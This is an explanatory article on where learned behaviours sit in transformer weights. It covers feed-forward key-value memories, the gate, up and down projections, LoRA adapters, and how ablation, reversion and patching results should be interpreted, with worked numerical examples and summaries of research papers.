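# Where learned behaviours sit in transformer weights, and what ablation can show about it

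## Feed-forward layers and what "stored in the weights" can mean

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. Researchers often try to find which weights carry a particular behaviour, such as recalling a capital city or giving bad medical advice, by disabling one part of the network and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

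A behaviour often survives when part of the network is disabled, and there are at least three possible explanations. The disabled part may have had nothing to do with the behaviour. It may have had a duplicate elsewhere that was sufficient alone. Or later parts of the network may have changed their output in response to the different input and partly compensated. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model and cautioned against treating a weak effect as proof that a component is unimportant. Distinguishing these explanations requires some knowledge of how the parts of a transformer connect, and a decision about what "stored in this component" means, since the phrase can mean at least four different things.

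### The residual stream

At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for that token, and each layer adds two more vectors to it: one from the layer's attention heads and one from its feed-forward layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

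$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{FF}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention heads have added their part. (A rescaling step, layer normalisation, precedes each of these computations; the formula leaves it out.) Substituting each layer's equation into the next gives the final state as one long sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{FF}_\ell(h'_\ell)\big).$$

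Ablating one term in this sum leaves the others in place, so later layers still receive a mostly intact vector. Several terms can also push the stream in the same direction, in which case no single term accounts for the total push.

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of what it reads from them, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a head can bring information about "Australia" forward to "is", where the model has to produce the answer. A feed-forward layer applies the same function to each position separately, so it can use that information at "is" only if a head has already brought it there.

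After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. For locating a behaviour in the weights, the most useful quantity is often the logit margin, the difference between the logits of two competing answers. An ablation can reduce the margin from 8 to 2 without changing the answer, so an experimenter who records only the answer will miss that effect.

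### The feed-forward layer, in two forms

The original transformer used two weight matrices in each feed-forward layer:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the input vector $x$ to a longer vector of hidden values. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each hidden value separately (the original choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant offsets, which many later models omit.

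Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested versions with a third matrix. In the most successful family two matrices read the input in parallel, and the layer multiplies their outputs together element by element before the last matrix writes the result back. The version known as SwiGLU, without offsets, is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

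The sign $\odot$ stands for element-by-element multiplication. Swish is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to $z$ for large positive ones, so the gate can reduce a hidden unit's value to nearly zero or let it through. Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, so that both forms had the same number of weights. After full pre-training, the log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.677 with the ReLU layer. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain.

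The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families nonetheless adopted the gated form, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). The three matrices are now usually called the gate, up and down projections, and *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) lists these names beside the formula. Some models also split each feed-forward layer into many "experts", only a few of which process any given token. Barez and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as an example.

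Both forms break down into neurons. In the gated form neuron $j$ has a gate vector $g_j$, an up vector $u_j$ and a down vector $d_j$, and the whole layer is a sum over its $m$ neurons:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j(x)\,d_j,\qquad a_j(x)=\mathrm{Swish}(g_j\cdot x)\,(u_j\cdot x).$$

The activation $a_j(x)$ measures how strongly the neuron responds to this input, and $d_j$ determines what the neuron adds to the stream. The gate and up values are multiplied, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. For this reason, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, move all three vectors together when they transfer a neuron between models. The older form has a single read vector in place of the gate and up vectors. The division into reading and writing suggested an influential view, which Barez and colleagues trace to work from 2021, that feed-forward layers act as key-value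 memories in which the read side detects a pattern and the write side supplies the associated content.

Their size is another reason to look for learned behaviours in the feed-forward layers. With the conventional proportions, attention uses four $d\times d$ weight matrices and the feed-forward layer uses two $4d\times d$ matrices, so the feed-forward layer holds 8 of every 12 weights in a transformer layer. Even a small network with the layout of GPT-2 small has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, with 3,072 in each of its 12 layers.

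### Fine-tuning and adapters

Many of the experiments compare a model before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower set of examples. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. A cheaper method, LoRA, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it, the adapter, so that the layer computes

$$W_0x + BAx.$$

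$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, where $r$ (the rank) is far smaller than the width of the matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues report that a rank of one or two can be enough even when the full width is 12,288. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter initially changes nothing. Subtracting $BA$ from the adapted weights at any later time recovers $W_0$ exactly.

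That last property makes adapters convenient for research, because an experimenter can remove exactly what fine-tuning added to one matrix. But the location of the changes can mislead, because the experimenter chooses which matrices get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights and froze the feed-forward layers. The weight changes behind any new behaviour in those models are therefore all in the attention weights, even if the frozen feed-forward layers contribute much to producing it.

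### Four claims in one phrase

When someone says that a behaviour is stored in a component, they may mean any of these:

1. Training changed this component's weights when the model acquired the behaviour.
2. The behaviour fails without the component.
3. Installing the component alone, in a model that lacks the behaviour, produces it.
4. Editing the component is a good way to change the behaviour.

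The claim about changed weights is the easiest to check and usually the weakest, because full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight slightly. Testing each of the other claims requires an intervention, and none of them follows from the rest.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a model correctly answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, and its logit for "Sydney" minus its logit for "Canberra" is −4. Someone fine-tunes the model until it answers "Sydney", which changes three feed-forward layers. The change in layer 3 only makes answers shorter. The changes in layers 10 and 12 each add 6 to the margin between the two logits. For simplicity, these contributions are additive, so the new margin is −4 + 6 + 6 = 8.

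Now a researcher restores layer 10 to its old weights. The margin drops to 2 and the model still says "Sydney", so the behaviour does not need layer 10. Yet copying only the new layer 10 into the original model raises the margin from −4 to 2, and that model says "Sydney" too. Layer 12 gives the same two results. An attention head in layer 7, which fine-tuning did not change, carries "Australia" to the final position. If its output is set to zero, the model lacks information about the country and names some other city. Fine-tuning did not change layer 20 either, but the researcher can edit that layer to add an association that lowers the margin by 10 for this question alone. The model then says "Canberra" again, and its other behaviour stays the same.

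| Component | Weights changed | Behaviour fails without it | Produces it alone | Good place to edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Feed-forward layer 10 | Yes | No | Yes | Undoing its change is not enough |
| Feed-forward layer 12 | Yes | No | Yes | Undoing its change is not enough |
| Attention head in layer 7 | No | Yes | No | No, other questions about countries need it |
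| Feed-forward layer 20 | No | No | No | Yes |

Something like the pattern in the row for layer 20 occurs in real models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, the layer where a standard tracing method located a fact was almost no guide to the layer where an edit of that fact would succeed.

### Necessity, sufficiency and two kinds of effect

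Ablation means disabling a component by replacing its output or its weights with zero, an average or a value taken from another input. Setting the output of the head in layer 7 to zero is an ablation. Restoring layer 10 to the weights it had before fine-tuning is a milder operation called reversion, which removes only what fine-tuning added. Reverting the layer 7 head does nothing, because fine-tuning never changed it, but zeroing its output stops the model from producing the answer. "Without the component" is therefore ambiguous unless the experimenter says what replaced it.

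Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. The head in layer 7 is necessary for "Sydney", but layer 10 is not. Layer 10 is sufficient in the looser sense that its new weights alone change the original model's answer to "Sydney". Most experiments test this looser sense. They copy one component's activation or weights into a run or model that lacks the behaviour, and leave the rest of the network working. A positive result therefore shows that the component is sufficient given the rest of that network, and the result might change if the rest were different.

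In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) tested separately which components a prediction needs and which are sufficient to produce it, using a small model with the GPT-2 layout and counting single neurons and single channels of attention heads as components. Removing a set of 13 components changed a prediction, while removing 13 at random did not. Keeping 8 and zeroing every other component at that token position still produced the same token, which 8 random components never did on any of 115 predictions. These 8 are not a complete account of the prediction, because attention could still draw on earlier positions, where the whole network had run. In twelve models trained by other groups, Oskin reports sufficient sets of 2 to 16 components. The paper is a single-author preprint.

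Necessity and sufficiency are yes-or-no properties. Graded measurements need the notions of total and direct effect, which McGrath and colleagues take from the statistics of cause and effect. Let $Y$ be the quantity of interest, say the logit margin, on a fixed prompt. Let $z$ be a component's normal output and $z'$ its replacement. The total effect is the whole change in $Y$ when the experimenter swaps $z$ for $z'$ and lets all later layers respond:

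$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(z') - Y(z).$$

The direct effect is the change in $Y$ when every other component keeps the output $m$ that it had in the undisturbed run:

$$\mathrm{DE} = Y(z', m) - Y(z, m).$$

In the invented case, reverting layer 10 has a direct effect of −6 on the margin. If this caused layer 12 to write 4 more towards "Sydney" than before, the total effect would be only −2.

Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can estimate the direct effect of zeroing a component without disabling it. They multiply the component's output by the unembedding matrix, with the final rescaling held at its original value, and reverse the sign. Only components at the position where the model makes its prediction can affect that prediction directly, because anything computed at an earlier position reaches the output through an attention head.

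Comparing the direct and total effects helps distinguish the explanations for why a behaviour survives ablation. If a component is irrelevant, both effects are near zero. If it has a duplicate, removing it lowers the margin noticeably, but not enough to flip the answer. If later layers compensate, the total effect is smaller than the direct one. However, a small direct effect alone doesn't show that a component is unimportant. The head in layer 7 may contribute nothing directly to either city's score and still be indispensable, because layers 10 and 12 depend on its output.

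### Weights are fixed, activations are not

All the effects just defined concern a component's output on some input. That output is an activation, which changes with the prompt while the weights stay fixed. In activation patching, an experimenter copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's. Both runs use the same weights, so the difference between the copied activation and the one it replaces comes entirely from the inputs, and it includes the effects of what all earlier layers computed.

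Comparing two models removes only part of this difficulty. Suppose fine-tuning changed a matrix from $W$ to $W+\Delta W$, and changes in earlier layers turned its input from $x$ into $x+\Delta x$. The matrix's output then differs between the two models by

$$(W+\Delta W)(x+\Delta x) - Wx = W\,\Delta x + \Delta W\,x + \Delta W\,\Delta x.$$

Copying the activation from the fine-tuned model into the original transfers all three terms at once. The term $W\,\Delta x$ does not depend on $\Delta W$, so it can be large even when $\Delta W$ is zero. In that case, the patch may restore the behaviour even though fine-tuning did not change this matrix. Copying the weights instead transfers only $\Delta W\,x$. This is evidence about this matrix, but it misses the last term, $\Delta W\,\Delta x$, which appears only when the earlier layers have changed as well.

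Sun and colleagues built their method on this distinction. They point out that a component can look critical in its activations because it gathers or amplifies signals from upstream, while the capability itself lies in other components' parameters. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) argues, from a mathematical model and a check on small networks trained for a synthetic lookup task, that the two kinds of intervention can also give conflicting results at the same site. Such small networks provide little evidence about how often this happens in a full-sized language model.

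## How the gate, up and down projections share one learned change

When a behaviour has been traced to one gated feed-forward layer, there is no unique way to divide it into shares for the gate, up and down projections, because the contributions of the three matrices multiply.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The key-value view of feed-forward layers comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, a preprint that later papers usually cite as 2021. It concerns the older layer with two matrices. Without offsets, that layer computes

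$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_{i} f(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i,$$

where $k_i$ is a row of the first matrix, $v_i$ a column of the second and $f$ the nonlinear function. The vector $k_i$ acts as a key: its product with $x$ is large when the input contains a certain pattern. The vector $v_i$ is the matching value, which the layer writes to the residual stream in proportion to the strength of the match.

To test the account, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly superficial, such as a shared last word. In higher layers they more often concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows. The evidence about values was weaker. The researchers checked whether the token each value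 vector promoted most was the actual next token in its key's top passage. The two matched in close to zero cases in the lower ten layers and in up to 3.5% of cases in the upper layers. The upper-layer rate is far above chance (0.0004%), but it leaves most values unexplained.

A single memory also rarely determined a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token the layer promoted most differed from the top token of every value vector.

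In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to look for shared concepts among the 30 tokens that each sampled value vector promoted most. In GPT-2, the annotators could assign 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. Increasing the weight of 10 value vectors reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half. Value vectors are therefore an effective place to intervene, but this result does not show where the toxic tendency came from.

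### One gated neuron, three vectors

A gated neuron with gate, up and down vectors $g$, $u$ and $d$ writes

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)\,d$$

to the residual stream (SiLU is another name for Swish). The key-value account carries over if the product of the first two factors counts as the strength of the match and $d$ as the value. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) uses this reading, as do methods that edit a single fact by changing only the down projection.

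In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the three vectors of each neuron in 12 models from families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They point out that the up projection's output, $u\cdot x$, can be negative, so the same neuron may add its down vector on one input and subtract it on another. An older ReLU neuron without a gate could only add it. The paper also reports many neurons whose gate and up vectors are nearly at right angles but seem, on inspection, to represent the same concept. It calls this "double checking" because such a neuron responds strongly only if the input matches both vectors. Recognising a pattern in these neurons therefore depends on both the gate and up matrices.

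Fine-tuning normally changes all three vectors at once, and the gradients show why. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the training loss and $\delta$ its gradient with respect to the layer's output. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d}=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)(u\cdot x)\,\delta,$$

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u}=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)(d\cdot\delta)\,x,\qquad
\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g}=\mathrm{SiLU}'(g\cdot x)(u\cdot x)(d\cdot\delta)\,x.$$

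If the neuron is active on this input and $d$ has some component along $\delta$, all three gradients are nonzero (apart from one isolated point where the slope of SiLU is zero). A single training example then moves $g$ and $u$ along the input $x$, and $d$ along $\delta$. Each gradient also depends on the current values of the other vectors, so a longer $d$ makes the updates to $g$ and $u$ larger. Training does not confine what the model learns to one matrix unless the experimenter freezes the others.

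### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers for one neuron and one prompt. The gate factor is $\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)$, the up factor is $u\cdot x$, and the down factor measures how far $d$ pushes towards the learned answer. The neuron's output is the product of the three factors, which all equal 1 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raises the gate factor to 1.5, the up factor to 1.4 and the down factor to 1.3, so the output rises from 1 to 2.73. The model shows the new behaviour whenever this output exceeds 1.7.

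| Factors with their new values | Output | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, up and down | 2.73 | Yes |
| Up and down (gate reverted) | 1.82 | Yes |
| Gate and down (up reverted) | 1.95 | Yes |
| Gate and up (down reverted) | 2.10 | Yes |
| Gate only | 1.50 | No |
| Up only | 1.40 | No |
| Down only | 1.30 | No |
| None | 1.00 | No |

Reverting any one of the three factors leaves the behaviour intact, but reverting any two removes it. Installing only one new factor in the original neuron is the same as reverting the other two, so no factor produces the behaviour alone.

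The behaviour survives reverting any one of the three changes because fine-tuning pushed the neuron's output well past the threshold, and the surplus covers the loss of any one factor. The neuron has no backup copy of any change. If the up vector duplicated what the gate vector had learned, installing one of them would be enough. With the same weights, a threshold of 1.9 instead of 1.7 would make the gate change necessary but not the other two, and a threshold of 1.45 would make the gate change sufficient on its own.

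Measuring the output instead of the behaviour removes the dependence on a threshold, but it doesn't produce shares that add up. Reverting the gate, up and down factors costs 0.91, 0.78 and 0.63 respectively. As fractions of the total gain of 1.73, these losses are 53%, 45% and 36%, which sum to 134%. Installing the factors one at a time yields gains of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, or only 69% of the total. Expanding the product shows where the discrepancy comes from:

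$$1.5\times1.4\times1.3-1=\underbrace{(0.5+0.4+0.3)}_{\text{single changes}}+\underbrace{(0.20+0.15+0.12)}_{\text{pairs}}+\underbrace{0.06}_{\text{all three}}.$$

Installing the factors separately captures only the terms in which a single factor changes. Reverting a factor removes every term in which it appears, so the three reversions together count each pairwise term twice and the three-way term three times. They sum to $1.2+0.94+0.18=2.32$, which is 134% of the total of 1.73.

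Splitting each joint term equally among its factors makes the shares sum to 100%, with 40% for the gate, 34% for up and 26% for down. But this split is a convention and doesn't predict the result of any single intervention. For example, reverting the gate removes 53% of the gain, not 40%.

In a real model, fine-tuning may turn the down vector in a new direction instead of lengthening it. If the vector did not push towards the learned answer at all before fine-tuning, the down factor started at 0. Reverting it would then remove the neuron's whole contribution to that answer, however much gate and up had changed. The new down vector would still have an effect only when gate and up activated the neuron.

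### Zeroing cannot tell the three matrices apart

Zeroing a matrix is cruder than reverting it. In a gated layer without offsets, zeroing any one of the three matrices has the same effect as deleting the layer, so zeroing cannot distinguish between them. If the gate or up weights are all zero, one factor in every product is zero, because $\mathrm{SiLU}(0)=0$, and so every product is zero. If the down weights are all zero, the output is zero whatever the products are. In all three cases, $\mathrm{FF}(x)=0$ for every input.

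If zeroing the gate projection destroys a behaviour, the finding is therefore about the whole layer. The same argument applies to the three vectors of a single neuron. *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) notes that a unit outputs zero when its gate or up weights are zero, and its discussion of offsets shows when the argument fails. If the up projection had an offset $b$, zeroing its weights would leave $b\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)$, an ordinary neuron without a gate. Replacing the up projection's output with its average would also leave the gate working.

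Reverting the learned change avoids the problem because it leaves the original matrix in place. Removing an adapter does the same. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) used adapter removal to compare the projections and found that removing gate adapters had the strongest average effect.

### The size of a weight change

A simpler approach is to subtract the old weights from the new ones and see which matrix changed most. Unfortunately, this comparison depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. For any nonzero constant $c$,

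$$(c\,u\cdot x)\,\frac{d}{c}=(u\cdot x)\,d,$$

so multiplying a neuron's up vector by $c$ and dividing its down vector by $c$ changes nothing that the model computes. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the same identity for a whole layer, with a separate constant for each neuron. If both the original and the fine-tuned model are rescaled in this way, the measured change in up is $c$ times as large and the change in down is $c$ times smaller. With $c=10$, two changes of equal size differ by a factor of 100.

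*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that the gate does not have this freedom, because SiLU does not scale in proportion to its input. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output from about 0.73 to about 1.76, which is more than double.

Dividing each change by the size of the original vector cancels $c$, provided both models use the same scale. If they don't, even reversion can mislead. In the worked example, multiplying the up vector by 1.3 and dividing the down vector by 1.3 in the fine-tuned model only changes the up factor to 1.82 and returns the down factor to 1, so the output is still 2.73. Reverting down now has no effect, while reverting up reduces the output to 1.5 and ends the behaviour. Up therefore appears necessary and down irrelevant, even though the fine-tuned model computes exactly what it did before.

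Such rescaling happens in practice. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, notes that some compression methods shift scale between paired matrices. Kim proved that rescaling can produce any ranking of components by gradient size without changing the model's function. The proof covers the up and down vectors of gated neurons, although many of the experiments concerned attention heads. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, two rescaled versions of one classifier made identical predictions before pruning. Kim then used the gradient ranking to remove 22 heads from each version. Four of the 22 differed, and afterwards one version had an accuracy of 50.92% and the other 94.84%. Kim also found that eight public models needed only mild corrections, by factors between 0.837 and 1.077, to balance their paired matrices. Comparisons between models that have not been deliberately rescaled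 may therefore be less distorted than the proof allows.

Scale also affects where training puts a change. Doubling $u$ and halving $d$ halves the gradient of $u$, so the relative change in $u$ from a step of plain gradient descent is a quarter of what it was. The relative change in $d$ is four times as large. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) tested how such rescaling affects training in a 48-layer gated model. At one rescaling strength, ordinary training ended with a perplexity 34.78 points higher (worse) than training with a method designed to correct for the rescaling. The corrected method's perplexity was close to the unscaled model's 28.48. Each configuration was run only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

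### Superposition

The worked example uses a single neuron, but a behaviour usually involves many. One reason may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents as a direction in the space of neuron activations. A layer with 3,072 neurons could represent at most 3,072 features if each feature needed its own neuron, or if the features' directions all had to be at right angles to one another.

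Many more directions fit if the angles between them can differ slightly from 90 degrees. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018, so reading one feature picks up only about 2% of another. This interference stays manageable as long as few features are active at once.

Two neurons can illustrate this with three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

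$$A=(1,0),\qquad B=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad C=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

When only A is active, reading along B or C gives $-\tfrac12$, which a ReLU turns into zero. The network can tell the three features apart if they occur one at a time. If A and B occur together, each reads at half its normal strength. Deleting the second neuron leaves A unchanged, but B and C both become $(-\tfrac12,0)$ and the network can no longer distinguish them.

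In a large layer, the damage to any one feature can be far smaller. If a feature has equal weight in 400 neurons, deleting one neuron lowers the feature's reading by 0.25%. A behaviour that depends on this feature will probably survive, and the deletion may slightly disturb other behaviours that use the same neuron. Spreading a feature this way differs from redundancy, because no small group of these neurons has to carry the full feature.

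How much of a real model works this way is less clear. Gerstner and Schütze describe a range of views, from work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022 that treats features as overlapping directions to work by Gurnee and colleagues in 2023 that allows some features to have single neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a case for the original neurons in its title. (Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that try to break activations down into individual features.)

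### What gating does to single neurons

Gating may make single neurons less informative for another reason. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers on three tasks: adding 7 to a three-digit number, adding two numbers modulo 113, and counting how often each token occurs in a list. They compared dense feed-forward layers (the older form), gated layers, and mixture-of-experts layers with and without gates. In the mixture-of-experts layers, a router sent each token to one of four experts. In the main comparisons, each variant had about the same total number of feed-forward weights and five training runs.

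Addition modulo 113 is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. Earlier work had found that small transformers solve it by representing numbers as waves. Smithline and Mascioli therefore recorded how each neuron's activation varied with the correct answer and split that curve into frequencies. Their measure, Fourier concentration, is the share of the curve's power at its strongest frequency. They also applied it to principal components, the combinations of neurons along which activations vary most.

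| Layer | Average concentration in single neurons | Concentration in the top component |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Gated | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Gated mixture of experts | 0.16 | 0.46 |

The wave structure was still present in the gated layers, but in combinations of neurons instead of individual ones. Single neurons were about half as concentrated as in the dense layers, while the top component was at least as concentrated. Ten components accounted for practically all the variation in activations in the gated layers, compared with 85.8% in the dense layers.

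A check on one gated network suggests that the multiplication is the cause. Average concentration was 0.360 in the gate's output and 0.371 in the up projection's output, but only 0.220 in their product. Measuring either output alone would have missed the drop when the layer multiplies them. A simple linear classifier could recover the answer perfectly from either output or from their product.

These numbers should be read with some caution because only three of the five dense runs learned the task in the time allowed. An appendix gives the dense layers a mean accuracy of 66.8%, although the paper's main figure describes all variants as reaching about 100%. The failed runs probably do not explain the difference in concentration between dense and gated layers, since leaving out one outlying dense run, at 0.09, raises the dense average to about 0.40 and widens the gap. Concentration in the gated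 layers also varied a good deal between runs, with a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.12.

On the counting task, 93% of neurons in the first projection of the gated layers responded selectively to particular tokens, compared with 33% in the dense layers. So gating doesn't always make individual neurons harder to interpret.

The mixture-of-experts layers, by contrast, shifted work to attention. After Smithline and Mascioli zeroed the feed-forward output on the add-7 task, models with these layers still got 44.3% of digits right, against 11.9% for dense and 9.7% for gated models. The result was similar, 49.1%, when the router was frozen at its random starting values, so the shift did not require learned routing. On the counting task, no variant did much better than chance without its feed-forward layer. How the work was split between attention and feed-forward layers thus depended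 on both the architecture and the task, and Smithline and Mascioli do not claim that the same figures apply to large language models.

### Training only the keys or only the values

Even if a change normally spreads across all three matrices, experimenters can train just one and see how well the model learns. In *Empirical Study on Updating Key-Value Memories in Transformer Feed-forward Layers*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2024) first did this with single facts in two older models without gates. They changed an answer, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Seattle, by training either the first matrix (the keys) or the second (the values). In GPT-J, both methods installed almost every new answer, but training the keys did less damage to unrelated facts. On one dataset, it scored 28.89 for preserving those facts, against 6.04 for training the values. In GPT2-XL, training the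 values scored slightly higher, at 68.33 against 66.16.

They then put adapters on one projection at a time in Llama-2-7B, a gated model, using the same number of trainable weights each time. In one experiment, they trained the model on six language tasks together. In another, they trained it to follow general instructions and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Adapter on | Six-task average, rank 8 | Six-task average, rank 16 | MMLU, rank 8 | MMLU, rank 16 |
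|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 68.13 | 67.04 | 46.79 | 46.91 |
| Up | 68.29 | 68.18 | 46.99 | 47.02 |
| Down | 63.01 | 59.81 | 46.28 | 46.75 |

The gate and up adapters did clearly better than the down adapter on the six-task average, but the MMLU scores were nearly level. Results also varied by task. At rank 8, the down adapter scored 67.4 on sorting news posts by topic, more than 10 points ahead of the other two. The paper gives no error bars, so some of these differences may be noise.

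Qiu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to change when the model uses existing knowledge than to rewrite the knowledge. That fits the neuron formula, since a new down vector changes what the neuron writes on every input that activates it, while new gate or up vectors can change which inputs activate it. But the experimenters chose which matrix could change, so the comparison is weak evidence of where an ordinary fine-tuned model stores what it learned. In the worked example, a gate factor of 2.73, with the up and down factors left at 1, would produce the same output on that prompt.

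Later results only partly match the earlier study. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and measured how much reasoning ability the models kept. Adapters on the up projections alone gave a better balance between refusal and reasoning than adapters on all three projections, while adapters on gate alone or down alone did worse. Gate and up are both "keys" in the earlier study's terms, so the distinction between keys and values does not predict this result.

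Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained models that take both images and text on five new skills in sequence in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* Training only the gate and up projections improved the new skills by 30.5 points and lowered scores on eight other benchmarks by 2.1. Training the whole language model improved the new skills by 31.8 points but lowered the other scores by 23.3. Freezing the down projection therefore seems to protect existing abilities, though this comparison doesn't show how training it alone would perform.

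In *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026), a single adapter on the down projection of layer 1 in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct outperformed adapters on every feed-forward projection and adapters on all the attention projections. It averaged 63.0 across seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1 and 60.2 respectively. The projection was chosen using a score that ranks the model's 224 projections. The published comparison doesn't include gate alone or up alone in layer 1, so the advantage could come from that layer as much as from its down projection.

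## Removing one component

Training one projection at a time shows where a model can learn a behaviour. To find out which parts a trained model relies on, researchers disable one component and score the behaviour again. The result depends on what they put in the component's place, how they score the behaviour and what they compare the damage with.

### Replacing an activation

An attention head or feed-forward layer always writes some vector to the residual stream, so anyone who ablates it has to choose a substitute. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual choices and propose a new one. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt drawn at random. Their own method, optimal ablation, uses the constant vector that does the least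 damage on average:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x,a),\,M(x)\big).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M(x,a)$ is its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. Li and Janson find $a^*$ by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

Zero and mean ablation can give opposite results. Suppose a component outputs a single number $a$, and the logit margin for some behaviour is $a-7$. On four prompts $a$ is 9, 11, 9 and 11, so the margin is 2, 4, 2 and 4, and the model shows the behaviour every time. Zero ablation sets $a$ to 0, which makes the margin −7 on every prompt, and the behaviour disappears. Mean ablation sets $a$ to its mean of 10, which makes the margin 3 on every prompt, so the model still shows the behaviour. The behaviour requires a large contribution from this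 component, but the contribution doesn't have to vary with the prompt.

Mean ablation can also make an unimportant component look essential when zero ablation does not. Suppose another component outputs 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the rest, and the margin is 3 either way. A later neuron would lower the margin by 6 if it received a value between 4 and 6, but in normal use it never does. Zero ablation leaves the margin at 3, because 0 is one of the component's normal outputs. Mean ablation sets the output to 5, which triggers the neuron and lowers the margin to −3.

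Li and Janson call these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt. Spoofing happens when the substitute disrupts later layers, either because it resembles what a different prompt would produce or because it creates a combination of activations that never occurred in training. All four methods delete the same information, since none of the substitutes depends on the current prompt. Any difference between their results therefore comes from spoofing, and the best constant causes the least spoofing of any constant.

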